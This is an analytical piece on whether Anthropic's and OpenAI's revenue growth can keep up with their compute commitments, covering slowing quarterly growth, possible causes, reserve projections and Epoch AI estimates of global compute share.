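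Amodei was much less sure about timing. He thought AI might match the best human experts within one or two years, but that trillions in revenue could follow one, two or at most five years after that. A lab could be right about the technology and still fail because it ordered computing for 2028 and the customers came in 2030. Patel argued that someone who really expected such powerful AI should buy far more compute, and Amodei answered that being wrong by a year could destroy the company.

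### Why it might not

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, after rising 144 percent in the second, and the company expects its growth rate to decline over time. If each quarter's growth rate continued to be about a third of the previous quarter's, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year. Under the assumptions used in the table, Anthropic would then have about $67 billion of reserves left at the end of 2030. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, however, and 47 percent is still very fast growth for a single quarter.

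The consequences depend on why revenue slows. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that Anthropic can easily pay for its computing if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is near saturation. A shortage of compute is another possible cause of slower growth. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in a quarter when its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, which suggests that it was short of machines rather than customers. Price cuts and disappointment with some of its models probably also contributed to the slowdown.

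OpenAI's stall looks more like weak demand. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders said customers had not increased their spending, and that sources blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. That model came out in November, so it can't explain a weak October. OpenAI points to its growing advertising business and to new cybersecurity products. Advertising could help it earn something from free ChatGPT users, whom it currently serves at a loss.

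The supply of computing may also slow down OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that together they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will double their share in two and a half years and use about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling yearly spending on data centers and chips, from a starting point of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

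A shortage of computing would limit the labs' revenue, but it would also protect a lab that had ordered too much, because other companies would want its spare machines. The worst case for a lab is plentiful computing and too few customers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined commitments of more than $1.4 trillion make that case more likely, because suppliers are building capacity to match the labs' forecasts.
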